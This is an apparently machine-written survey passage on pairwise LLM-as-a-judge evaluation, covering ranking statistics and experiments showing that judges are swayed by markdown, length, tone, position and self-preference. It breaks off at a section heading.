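# Pairwise preference judging of language-model outputs: surface manipulation, ranking flips and information-based scoring

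## How pairwise judging turns answers into a ranking

Pairwise preference judging compares language models by their answers. Two models answer the same prompt, a judge picks the better answer or calls a tie, and a statistical procedure turns thousands of these verdicts into a ranking. The judge may be a person, but it is often an LLM judge, a language model prompted to assess other models' output. Both kinds of judge can be influenced by surface features, such as length, markdown, layout, tone and anything else that can change while the content stays the same. If these features affect enough verdicts, models change places in the ranking even though their abilities haven't changed.

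### What an LLM judge reads and returns

An early set-up that still looks typical comes from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They put the user's question and both answers into one prompt, under the names Assistant A and Assistant B. They instructed the judge to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, to write a short explanation, and to finish with a code for "A is better", "B is better" or "tie". A program then reads off the code. The instructions also forbid the judge to let order, length or the assistants' names affect the verdict. (This is a slightly awkward request, since the judge has to reward detail and ignore length, and the two usually come together.)

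The scoring procedure can also produce a tie. Because a verdict may depend on which answer comes first, Zheng and colleagues ran each comparison in both orders, counted a win only if the same answer won twice, and recorded a tie otherwise. Other designs record fractional wins. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so a program can compare the probabilities of the two verdicts and record, say, 0.8 of a win. AlpacaEval, a public benchmark that ranks chat models with an LLM judge, has worked this way since version 2.0.

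In pointwise scoring, the judge sees one answer at a time and gives it a score, from 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' version. Comparing two answers' scores still gives a pairwise result. Pointwise scoring needs fewer judgments when there are many models, because the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of models. But Zheng and colleagues expected it to miss small differences and to shift more when the judge model changes. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, also describe a hybrid in which the judge sees both answers and scores each. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o as judge, they found that asking directly for the better answer identified the preferred one in 90.5% of pairs on RewardBench, a dataset of labelled preferences, compared with 88.0% when the judge scored each answer separately. Smaller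 open judges often did better with separate scores.

In either format, the judge can also be given a reference, either a source text or a known good answer. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 got this right when asked directly. When it judged two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it declared $295 correct and wrote that 100 + 90 + 90 = 295. Across ten maths questions, each judged in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials. Zheng and colleagues then had GPT-4 solve each problem separately and put its solution in the judge's prompt as the reference, and the failures fell to 3 of 20. Twenty trials is very few, but the drop is large. The reference may have helped because, as the bookstore example suggests, the answers being judged can mislead GPT-4 on a problem it can solve alone.

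### Where the practice came from, and why it spread

Zheng and colleagues introduced two evaluation tools, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, in 2023. MT-Bench is a set of 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, maths and coding, each with a follow-up question to test whether a model can hold a conversation. Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors type any prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for either answer, a tie or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names after the vote. The platform chooses which models to pair, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out, and it adjusts those choices as models are added and removed. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) counted about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024 in *Chatbot Arena*, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) put the total above 3 million by April 2025.

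LLM judges offered something similar without the crowd, and much of their appeal was that they cost less. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, 1,000 judgments from its original GPT-4 judge cost $13.60 and took about 24 minutes, while crowdworkers cost $300 and took around ten hours. *AlpacaFarm*, the simulator from which AlpacaEval took its test prompts, had already made feedback 45 times cheaper than crowdwork. LLM judges were also useful for open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog post about Hawaii (one of the MT-Bench prompts). Nobody can write an answer key for such tasks as they can for a multiple-choice test, and older automatic measures that count word overlap with a reference answer work badly on them.

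Using language models in place of human judges gained acceptance because the two often agreed. Zheng and colleagues collected around 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students, on MT-Bench answers by six models. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the human voters in 85% of cases and the humans agreed with one another in 81%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

These numbers are accurate but easy to overinterpret. When ties and order-dependent verdicts are included, GPT-4 agreed with the humans 66% of the time and the humans agreed with each other 63% of the time, where guessing would give 33%. The six models also ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, a base model with no chat training, so many of the comparisons were easy. Agreement rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones, so the judge and the humans disagreed most on the comparisons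 that determine neighbouring places in a ranking. According to AlpacaEval's documentation, its GPT-4 judge matched the majority of human annotators 69.2% of the time, and a rule that always picks the longer answer matched it 62.2% of the time.

A judge can also agree with human preferences and still pick the wrong answer. *JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on pairs in which one answer is objectively correct and the other is wrong. GPT-4o scored 56.57%, not far above chance, even with a prompt that made it write its own reference answer first.

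By 2026 pairwise judging had spread well beyond chat. *Organizing, Orchestrating, and Benchmarking Agent Skills at Ecosystem Scale* (2026) has an LLM judge compare the finished work of AI agents, with slides and web pages converted to images, and videos to sampled frames. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026) ranks systems that translate between Japanese and English. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) uses the method to predict how difficult medical exam questions are, and *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) proposes ranking conference submissions this way so that borderline papers get the extra human reviews. Developers also use verdicts to adjust a model towards the answers a judge prefers, so the judge's preferences can shape later models as well as the ranking of existing ones. *FairJudge* (2026) lists this practice,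 called preference-based alignment, alongside evaluation as a main use of LLM judges.

### From verdicts to a ranking

The simplest summary is the win rate against a fixed baseline. Every model answers the same prompts, the judge compares each answer with the baseline's, and the model's score is its share of wins. AlpacaEval first used OpenAI's text-davinci-003 as the baseline, then switched to GPT-4 Turbo in version 2.0. On a leaderboard in its documentation, with GPT-4 as judge, GPT-4 has a win rate of 95.3%, vicuna-13b has 70.4%, and the baseline has 50% by definition.

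Comparing each model with a single baseline takes far fewer comparisons than judging every pair. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) ranked 22 models on 750 prompts, which took 16,500 comparisons against one baseline and 173,250 for all possible pairs. However, the ranking then depends on the choice of baseline. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that a different baseline could put the same models in a different order.

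The Bradley–Terry model uses results against many opponents. It gives each model $i$ a single strength $\beta_i$ and derives the chance of winning from the difference between two strengths:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_i - \beta_j)}}$$

Rearranged, this says that the log-odds of a win equal the gap in strength:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_i - \beta_j$$

Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. This is done by maximising the sum of $W_{ij} \ln P(i \text{ beats } j)$ over all pairs, where $W_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ beat $j$. The basic formula doesn't cover ties, so *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) counts each tie as half a win for both sides. Adding the same number to every strength leaves every probability unchanged, so only the differences between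 strengths matter, and Chiang and colleagues set one model's strength to zero.

Public leaderboards usually show the gaps on a scale borrowed from chess, the Elo scale, where

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

Suppose one model beats another in 60% of comparisons. The odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and the natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, which is the gap in strength. On the Elo-style scale the gap is 400 × log₁₀(1.5), or about 70 points. Other win rates convert in the same way:

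| Win rate | Log-odds gap | Elo-style points |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.040 | 7 |
| 55% | 0.201 | 35 |
| 60% | 0.405 | 70 |
| 75% | 1.099 | 191 |
| 90% | 2.197 | 382 |

Small leads on a leaderboard are thus very small in practice: ten points correspond to winning about 51.4% of the time.

The formula also makes the strong assumption that one number per model is enough. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the score gaps add up to 0.811. The formula then predicts that A beats C about 69% of the time, but real judges may prefer A at a different rate.

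Chatbot Arena first ranked models with Elo, the chess rating system, which updates two ratings after every game, so its results depend on the order of the games. It switched to Bradley–Terry in December 2023, and LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), the post announcing the change, cited much more stable ratings. Bradley–Terry and plain win rates often produce similar rankings. If every model is compared only with the same baseline, the rankings are identical, because each Bradley–Terry score is then the win rate on another scale. With several opponents the rankings can differ, because a win over a strong opponent raises a Bradley–Terry score more than a win over a weak one, while the win rate counts both equally. *JP-TL-Bench* reports both measures and warns of minor discrepancies for this reason.

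### Two kinds of flip, and two causes

A verdict flip occurs when the judge changes which of two answers it prefers. In an example from Zheng and colleagues, GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan, one from GPT-3.5 and one from Vicuna-13B. It preferred whichever answer came first, and both times described it as more detailed. A ranking flip occurs when two models swap order in the aggregate ranking.

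A ranking can stay the same after many verdicts flip, or change after only a few do. Suppose two models have met 1,000 times, with a score of 520 to 480. If 200 verdicts flip, 100 each way, the score doesn't change. If 21 flip, all towards the weaker model, that model takes the lead. The rate of verdict flips therefore doesn't show how fragile a ranking is, because the result also depends on whether the flips favour one model and how close the scores were to begin with.

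Noise is variation that doesn't systematically favour either model, as when a judge gives different verdicts on repeated runs. It shrinks with more data. For two equal models, the standard error of the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points with 1,000 independent verdicts and 0.5 with 10,000. Noise alone can reorder models with similar win rates. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard above, guanaco-65b leads vicuna-13b by 1.4 points, but each win rate has a standard error of 1.6. Chiang and colleagues allow for this by ranking one model above another only if their confidence intervals do not overlap, so models with similar scores can share a rank.

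Bias is a judge's consistent preference for a feature of the answers, and collecting more verdicts doesn't remove it. If a preference for long answers flips 3 of every 100 verdicts in favour of the wordier of two equal models, that model's win rate settles at 53%, a lead of about 21 Elo-style points, and more verdicts only make the wrong figure more precise. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model doesn't reveal the bias either. *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) notes that the standard ranking models treat all comparisons as equally reliable, so a win earned by length adds to a model's estimated strength like any other win. Corrections for length and style have to be added to the basic model.

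AlpacaEval's documentation measures the two causes separately, although its "bias" is broader and covers any mismatch between a judge's usual verdict and the human majority. It reports that the GPT-4 judge's usual verdict differed from the majority in 28.4% of cases, and that a single verdict differed from the judge's usual one in 14.6%. For individual humans the second figure was 34.3%. The judge can therefore agree with the majority more often than a person does (69.2% against 65.7%), because a single human vote is very noisy and the judge's consistency makes up for much of its systematic error.

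### Human votes and LLM verdicts

The same formula turns Arena votes and LLM verdicts into the same kind of ranking table, but researchers can test the two in different ways. They can edit an answer and show it to an LLM judge again to see whether the verdict changes, as many times as the budget permits. An Arena vote is cast once by an anonymous visitor who supplied the prompt and applied private standards. Researchers can reanalyse the stored votes, drop some or adjust for length, but they can't ask the same visitor to vote again on a shorter version of an answer.

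Benchmarks that use LLM judges also cite agreement with human votes as evidence of their quality. AlpacaEval reports a rank correlation of 0.98 with Chatbot Arena, and *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) claims 98.6% agreement with Arena's rankings for its LLM-judged test, Arena-Hard-Auto, at $20 per evaluation. Comparing rankings in this way can reveal a bias that only the LLM judge has, but it is much less likely to reveal one that people share. A preference for longer answers may well be a shared bias. In AlpacaEval's data, when two answers differed noticeably in length, GPT-4 chose the longer one 68% of the time and crowdworkers did so 64% of the time.

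## Experiments that change an answer's surface and keep its content

In AlpacaEval's data, GPT-4 and crowdworkers both preferred longer answers. They may have favored length itself, or the longer answers may have been better. Researchers can separate the two explanations by changing only an answer's layout, markdown, length or wording and counting how often the judge's verdict changes. If the content stays the same, only the surface can explain a consistent shift.

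### What researchers edit and what they count

The most direct design pits two versions of one answer against each other. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, a study in Transactions on Machine Learning Research, took 50 questions on maths, coding, creative writing, facts and instruction following. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content for each question once in markdown and once in plain prose. A judge without bias should call a tie, so Soumik scored bias as the difference between two shares of verdicts:

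$$b = P(\text{judge picks markdown}) - P(\text{judge picks prose})$$

The score runs from −1 to +1, and ties count for neither side. If a judge never calls a tie, a score of +0.76 means it picks markdown in 88% of pairs. Soumik used the same formula for length (longer minus shorter) and position. In the position test, the judge saw the same answer twice, and the score is the share of verdicts for the first copy minus the share for the second.

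Surface changes are most likely to sway the judge in equal pairs like these, because it has little else to go on. Other designs start from two answers of unequal quality and edit one of them, which shows whether the surface can outweigh a real difference. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, use this design and also allow for judges that change their verdict when they see the same prompt again. They send every original prompt twice and subtract the rate at which verdicts change without any edit. If 12% of verdicts change after an edit and 4% change on a plain repeat, the edit accounts for 8 percentage points. They report a bias only when the 95% confidence interval for this figure is entirely above 5 percentage points.

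It also matters which answer is edited. CALM, the collection of bias tests from which Lukassen and colleagues took their material, pads only the worse answer. This can expose a judge that favors padding, but it can't reveal a bias against padding, which would push the judge toward the correct choice. Lukassen and colleagues added tests that pad the better answer.

### Whether the content really stays the same

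Some edits, by design, cannot change an answer's content, or are unlikely to. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) changes only spelling and punctuation, using fixed rules that never add, remove or reorder content words, though not every edited text was checked. In *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), some edits only attach a label, such as the name of a famous model, and leave the answer unchanged.

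Changing an answer's length or tone requires a rewrite, usually by another language model, and someone then has to check what the rewrite changed. Human raters saw no measurable change in quality in the rewrites for *Inside the Unfair Judge*. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) read 50 of the 500 edited examples for each new kind of bias they tested and found the facts intact. This is reassuring but limited evidence, because a clean sample of 50 is compatible with a fault rate of up to about 6%, and some of the judges' reported error rates are smaller than that.

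Human review can find many errors in a language model's edits. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues at RAND (2026) had a language model rewrite transcripts of AI agents so that the agents broke a rule. Reviewers had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts, but they accepted the team's simpler edits to ordinary answers without changes.

Length is the hardest surface feature to change without changing content, because a longer answer may say more. Soumik had Gemini 2.5 Flash expand answers from an average of 64 words to 178, with instructions to add no new facts, but an extra explanation can help a reader even if it contains no new fact. In 16 of the 50 pairs, the rewrite was shorter than the original. Soumik counted the original as the longer answer in those pairs, so a vote for the longer answer was a vote against the rewrite.

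As a control, Soumik cut 25 full answers to about 40% of their length, and every judge preferred the full version at least 88% of the time. The judges apparently notice missing material, although a judge that always picked the longer answer would get a perfect score. The control also doesn't show that the expansions added no content.

### Markdown and spacing

Soumik queried five judges between April and June 2025, with a plain prompt that asked for a verdict and reasons. Their bias scores were:

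| Judge | Markdown over prose | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The markdown scores are mostly very large. If two models gave answers with the same content but only one used markdown, Gemini 2.5 Pro's preference would put them about 350 Elo-style points apart. The scores average over both orders of the answers, so a preference for whichever answer comes first can't explain them.

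In this test, position hardly mattered when the two answers were identical, with no judge's score exceeding 0.04. But identical answers are an obvious tie, so this result doesn't rule out an effect on answers that differ. Soumik had real MT-Bench answers judged in both orders and counted disagreements as ties. GPT-4o's share of ties rose from 4% to 21%, so order decided a fair number of its verdicts.

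Markdown may be easier to read, so preferring it isn't necessarily a bias. To check, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked it 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude Sonnet 4 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. The gap for the Gemini judges is too large for the small sample to explain. Still, two readers, one of them the study's author, are weak evidence of what people prefer, especially since they agreed on only 53% of the pairs.

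The results by topic could also fit the readability explanation, since headings and lists plausibly help more in a worked solution than in a story. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude chose markdown in every maths comparison, whereas on creative writing Claude had no preference and GPT-4o leaned towards prose (−0.45).

Dev and colleagues tested more trivial changes, such as blank lines and indentation, with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges. Gemini 3 Pro only validated the edits, and Claude Opus 4.5 judged only agent transcripts, whose content had changed. The judges scored answers one at a time, on roughly ten items from each of three benchmarks. PERSUADE consists of student essays graded from 1 to 6, while HarmBench and FORTRESS are safety benchmarks with mostly yes-or-no labels. The figures below are the share of scores that matched the expected score, averaged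 over the four judges. They are matched to the three layout tests on the assumption that the paper numbers the tests in the order it describes them.

| Edit | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (same answer again) | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
| Blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces within lines | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
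| Shorter version | 47.5% | not tested | 72.5% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |

Dev and colleagues' experiments are too small to show which edits matter most, so their conclusion that formatting changes reduce reliability more than semantic ones do is hard to accept. On the essays, the judges matched the expected grade only 37.5% of the time with no edit, so 35% and 40% after layout changes look like ordinary inconsistency. On HarmBench, indentation lowered reliability by 18 points and longer versions raised it slightly. The pattern was nearly reversed on FORTRESS, where indentation lowered reliability by about 3 points and longer versions lowered it by 18. With ten items, one item moves a judge's score by ten points. The results are still a good reason to test how a judge reacts to layout.

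A judge may favour formatting when two answers have equal content, yet still choose a correct plain answer over a formatted wrong one. Yin and colleagues put wrong solutions to maths problems into LaTeX with labelled steps and left the correct solutions in plain text. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the correct solution in 97.6% of pairs, gpt-oss-120b in 95.2% and Gemma 4 26B in 91.2%. These judges are newer than Soumik's, so part of the difference may come from better models. But the two results are compatible if layout has the most influence when the judge detects few other differences between the answers. Models with adjacent ranks probably produce many such pairs.

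### Length and tone

Judges differ more on length than on markdown. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues padded answers and counted how often a judge rated the padded version above the original. All the judges they tried were vulnerable, but GPT-4 was much less so than the others. In Soumik's test, judges differed even in the direction of their preference. The Gemini judges and Llama favoured longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. Claude's score of −0.12 is weak evidence that it prefers shorter answers, since it reflects a margin of only 6 verdicts in 50, about one standard error from zero. Llama's score is 0.56 higher than Claude's, or roughly three standard errors, which is stronger evidence that judges differ.

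Accuracy also varied between judges in Yin and colleagues' experiments. On maths problems where the wrong answer was wordier, Claude Opus 4.6 was right 94.0% of the time and gpt-oss-120b 95.0%, but Gemma 4 26B only 76.4%.

The newest judges may now penalize padding. Lukassen and colleagues tested five models from 2026 (GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B) with a prompt that told them to ignore length. Padding the better answer biased all five models, while padding the worse answer biased none.

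This may not be a fault. GPT-4-Turbo had written both answers in each pair to be correct and complete, and the better one was supposed to be better only in clarity and coherence. Padding may remove that advantage, in which case a judge is right to switch to the other answer. The result therefore suggests that judges favor padding less than they used to, but it is weaker evidence of a new bias against length.

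An answer's tone can also affect how it is judged. Lukassen and colleagues also used answers that GPT-4-Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. They mainly tested typed decision models, which are cheaper than LLM judges and return a probability for each option without writing any text. When the better answer had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. The 2026 LLM judges were less biased across the tests as a whole.

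In Yin and colleagues' data, assertive wording on wrong answers and hesitant wording on correct ones did little harm, and the three judges were still right 92% to 99% of the time. Fabricated citations did much more harm, reducing accuracy to 78.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% for Gemma. But a citation isn't purely a surface feature, because it adds a claim of evidence that wasn't in the original answer. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) found similar unevenness in an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was a strong judge but highly susceptible to several of the 12 biases tested.

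### Self-preference

A judge may also favour its own answers, but this is hard to distinguish from a preference for familiar style, or from a good model correctly recognising good work. Zheng and colleagues had too little data to tell which it was. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on 100 AlpacaEval prompts. To hold quality constant, they used only pairs of answers that two other judges, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had scored within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale. They measured how often a model picked its own answer in both orders, and subtracted a baseline, the rate at which it picked a designated answer when both answers came from other models. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 19.3%, against 42.2%. Eight models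 favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three were close to neutral.

The baseline that Yang and colleagues subtract doesn't remove general tastes in style, although they argue that it does. Each answer in a baseline pair is the designated one in turn, so the baseline equals half the share of pairs on which the judge gives the same verdict in both orders, whatever style it prefers. A model that writes in bullet points, and prefers them in anyone's answer, would still appear to favour itself. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) gives some support to the idea that general tastes explain apparent self-preference. It found that judges rate text more highly when it has low perplexity, meaning that the judge can easily predict it. It is also unclear whether better models are fairer. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which compared judges with gold-standard judgments, found less self-preference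 in larger models, whereas Yang and colleagues found that greater capability often didn't come with less bias.

### Prompts meant to reduce the bias

Soumik compared nine judging strategies, counting the plain prompt as one. The others included running both orders, scoring against a rubric, reasoning step by step before the verdict, taking a majority vote over several runs or several models, and supplying a reference. The "combined" strategy used a rubric and step-by-step reasoning in both orders. The main measure was agreement with human votes on 400 MT-Bench comparisons. Five gains were statistically significant when taken one at a time:

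| Judge | Strategy | Agreement, before and after | Gain in points | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Combined | 58.0% → 69.5% | 11.5 | < 0.0001 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Combined | 63.5% → 71.0% | 7.5 | < 0.0001 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Step-by-step reasoning | 58.0% → 65.2% | 7.3 | 0.0009 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Both orders | 63.5% → 68.2% | 4.7 | 0.004 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Combined | 65.0% → 69.5% | 4.5 | 0.011 |

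With 20 comparisons, some are likely to look significant by chance. The top three gains remain significant after the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which requires smaller p-values when there are many tests. Under McNemar's test, which Soumik also reports, only the top two do, which may be why the paper says three in some places and two in others. No strategy significantly helped Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-4o.

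Better agreement with people didn't mean less surface bias. The combined strategy raised Claude's markdown score from +0.68 to +0.73 and barely changed Gemini 2.5 Pro's. It also raised the length score for every judge except Gemini 2.5 Pro, with GPT-4o's rising from −0.04 to +0.28. Step-by-step reasoning alone lowered the markdown score to +0.49 for Claude and +0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Some of the improvement in agreement probably comes from ties. The human labels were ties in 24% of comparisons, but Gemini 2.5 Flash called a tie in only 4%, so turning its inconsistent verdicts into ties will often match the human label. On LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other has superficial appeal, running both orders lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the correct labels from 73.4% to 62.3%, because the procedure discarded correct verdicts.

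Yin and colleagues found that warning the judge about a bias in advance changed accuracy by about one percentage point at most for length and formatting. For formatting, accuracy fell slightly with all three judges. The warning did help against fabricated citations, where Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy rose from 78.8% to 90.6%.

Their other method has the judge check its own verdict for bias and then decide again. This raised Gemma's accuracy from 76.4% to 91.6% on length and from 91.2% to 95.6% on formatting. Across seven biases and three judges, it helped in 20 of 21 cases, although many of the gains were only one or two percentage points, which is close to the sampling error with 500 pairs. The judge was also told which bias to look for. When Claude Opus 4.6 was told only to look for bias in general, its accuracy on length rose from 94.0% to 94.8%, compared with 98.6% when the bias was named.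 Its accuracy on formatting didn't improve.

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had the judge choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and took the majority verdict. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in the models that had shown a marked bias. The baseline scored each answer on its own, so the improvement may come partly from showing the judge both answers together.

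### Google's guidance on auditing judges

Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* that Google recommended a three-part audit for LLM judges in October 2026. The known problems listed in the guidance include preferences for long answers, good grammar and formatting, and related models. The first step of the audit is to show the judge the same output several times and measure how much its scores vary. Large variation suggests an ambiguous scoring rubric.

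The second step is to compare the judge with human experts, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement, such as Cohen's kappa. Suppose 90 of 100 test outputs are acceptable and a judge passes all 100. It agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its kappa is zero because it hasn't distinguished good outputs from bad ones. Google's *Set up a basic judge model (part 2)*, a page for web developers, suggests 30 to 50 human-rated examples for this comparison. That is enough to expose a useless judge, but with 50 examples, an agreement rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points.

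Google's third step is to use several judges. Separate evaluators can each score one criterion, so that polished formatting is less likely to raise the accuracy score. At least two different models should assess the same output.

A judge could pass the audit Lagonsin describes and still strongly prefer markdown. Such a judge can be stable, and its agreement with people can even improve, as Claude Sonnet 4's did under Soumik's combined strategy while its markdown score rose. Adding a second model may not help, since four of Soumik's five judges, from three different companies, shared the preference. Editing the answers tests for it directly, and Soumik has released the study's 375 test pairs for this kind of screening.

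## Experiments that compare side-by-side judging with separate scoring

Soumik measured judges' preference for markdown by showing them two versions of an answer at once. Seeing both versions may itself cause part of that preference, because a judge that reads only one has nothing to compare it with. Several groups have tested this by evaluating the same answers with both pairwise judging and pointwise scoring. Their results conflict, and much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the kind of answers they used.

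### Rewriting the losing answer

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, studied "distractors", which are changes to an answer that are irrelevant to the criterion in the judge's instructions. They tested assertiveness (a confident, authoritative tone), prolixity (longer and more complex wording) and sycophancy (a flattering, overly agreeable tone). The judges were Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-72B and a 3B model from each family.

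Each judge first chose between two original MT-Bench answers. OpenAI's o3-mini then rewrote the losing answer with one distractor, under instructions to leave the facts alone and even to keep any errors. If the judge now preferred the rewritten answer, that counted as a flip. In the pointwise version, the judge scored each answer from 1 to 7, and the higher score decided the preference. Averaged over the three distractors, the flip rates were:

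| Judge | Pairwise | Pointwise |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

That is about 35% for pairwise judging and 9% for pointwise scoring. The larger judges did no better than the small ones.

A flip here means that the judge changed its own first verdict, which may have been wrong. An insensitive judge can also have a low flip rate, since one that gave nearly every answer a 6 would almost never flip. Tripathi and colleagues' second experiment addresses both problems. They took 400 prompts from IFEval, a test of instruction following, and simplified them so that each had three formatting rules, such as a set number of paragraphs or required keywords. A program could then check which answers complied. When both answers followed every rule and one had a distractor, the pointwise scores tied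 in 85% to 93% of pairs. The pairwise judges called a tie in only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties.

The researchers then made the worse answer break one, two or three rules and gave it an assertive tone. The two large judges became much less accurate in pairwise judging, especially when the answer broke only one or two rules. Their pointwise accuracy hardly changed, so their scores on this criterion reflected a real difference between the answers.

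Finally, Tripathi and colleagues tried to move models up a ranking by making their answers more assertive. They ranked the six MT-Bench models under each format, altered the answers of the three lowest, and ranked the models again. With Llama-3.3-70B as the pairwise judge, GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B all climbed sharply. The pointwise ranking changed much less.

However, the three lowest models in the pointwise ranking were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4. A ranking that puts GPT-4 in the bottom half is hard to trust, even if it is stable. The experiment shows that pairwise rankings are easier to manipulate, but it gives little reason to think the pointwise ranking was more accurate. Tripathi and colleagues also left out GPT judges, partly because of their strong position bias, so the result is based on four open models from 2024.

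### Answers that look good and miss the instruction

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) measured accuracy directly in *The Comparative Trap*, using the adversarial part of LLMBar. It contains 319 pairs in which the worse answer looks good but doesn't follow the prompt. In one pair, the task is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The first answer lists many applications, from self-driving cars to fraud detection, and the second describes a robot vacuum cleaner that maps a room. The second is correct because it gives one example, as instructed.

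For comparison, the paper also uses 1,131 human judgments of ordinary MT-Bench answers. The table gives each judge's accuracy as a percentage. PRePair is the paper's own method, described below.

| Judge | Adversarial: pointwise | Pairwise | PRePair | MT-Bench: pointwise | Pairwise | PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
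| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

The GPT-3.5 row is now history. On the adversarial pairs, that model did worse than guessing in pairwise judging, and nobody would choose it as a judge today. Its 16-point gap between the formats on those pairs is also the largest of the four. For GPT-4o the gap is 1.9 points, or six pairs out of 319. Jeong and colleagues first posted the paper in June 2024, and the newest judge in it is the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the gap could well be negligible for current models on pairs like these. (They also tested Llama-3.1-8B, but two of their tables give different pairwise accuracies for it, 48.6% and 61.4%. The second equals its pointwise accuracy, which would mean no gap at all.)

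On the ordinary answers the result reverses, and all four GPT judges did better with pairwise judging. Part of this could be an artefact, because the pointwise judges gave whole-number scores on MT-Bench, which may have produced too many ties. But pairwise judging also did better on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, where scores could be fractional and ties weren't possible. GPT-4o scored 93.9% there with pairwise judging and 90.2% with pointwise, which fits the small pairwise advantage that Wang and colleagues found with the same model.

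PRePair is designed to combine the two formats. The judge reads the prompt with one answer and writes a short evaluation, then does the same for the other answer in a separate call. In a third call, it sees both answers with their evaluations and picks the better one. This takes more computation than a single comparison, although the evaluations can be reused when an answer is compared with others.

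Compared with plain pairwise judging, PRePair raised accuracy on the adversarial pairs by about 11 percentage points on average across six judges. The paper's headline figure of 24.48% is a relative gain. Nearly all of the improvement came from the weaker judges, and GPT-4o judged only one more pair correctly. On MT-Bench, PRePair lowered the accuracy of GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini by two or three points.

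### Why a comparison might amplify surface features

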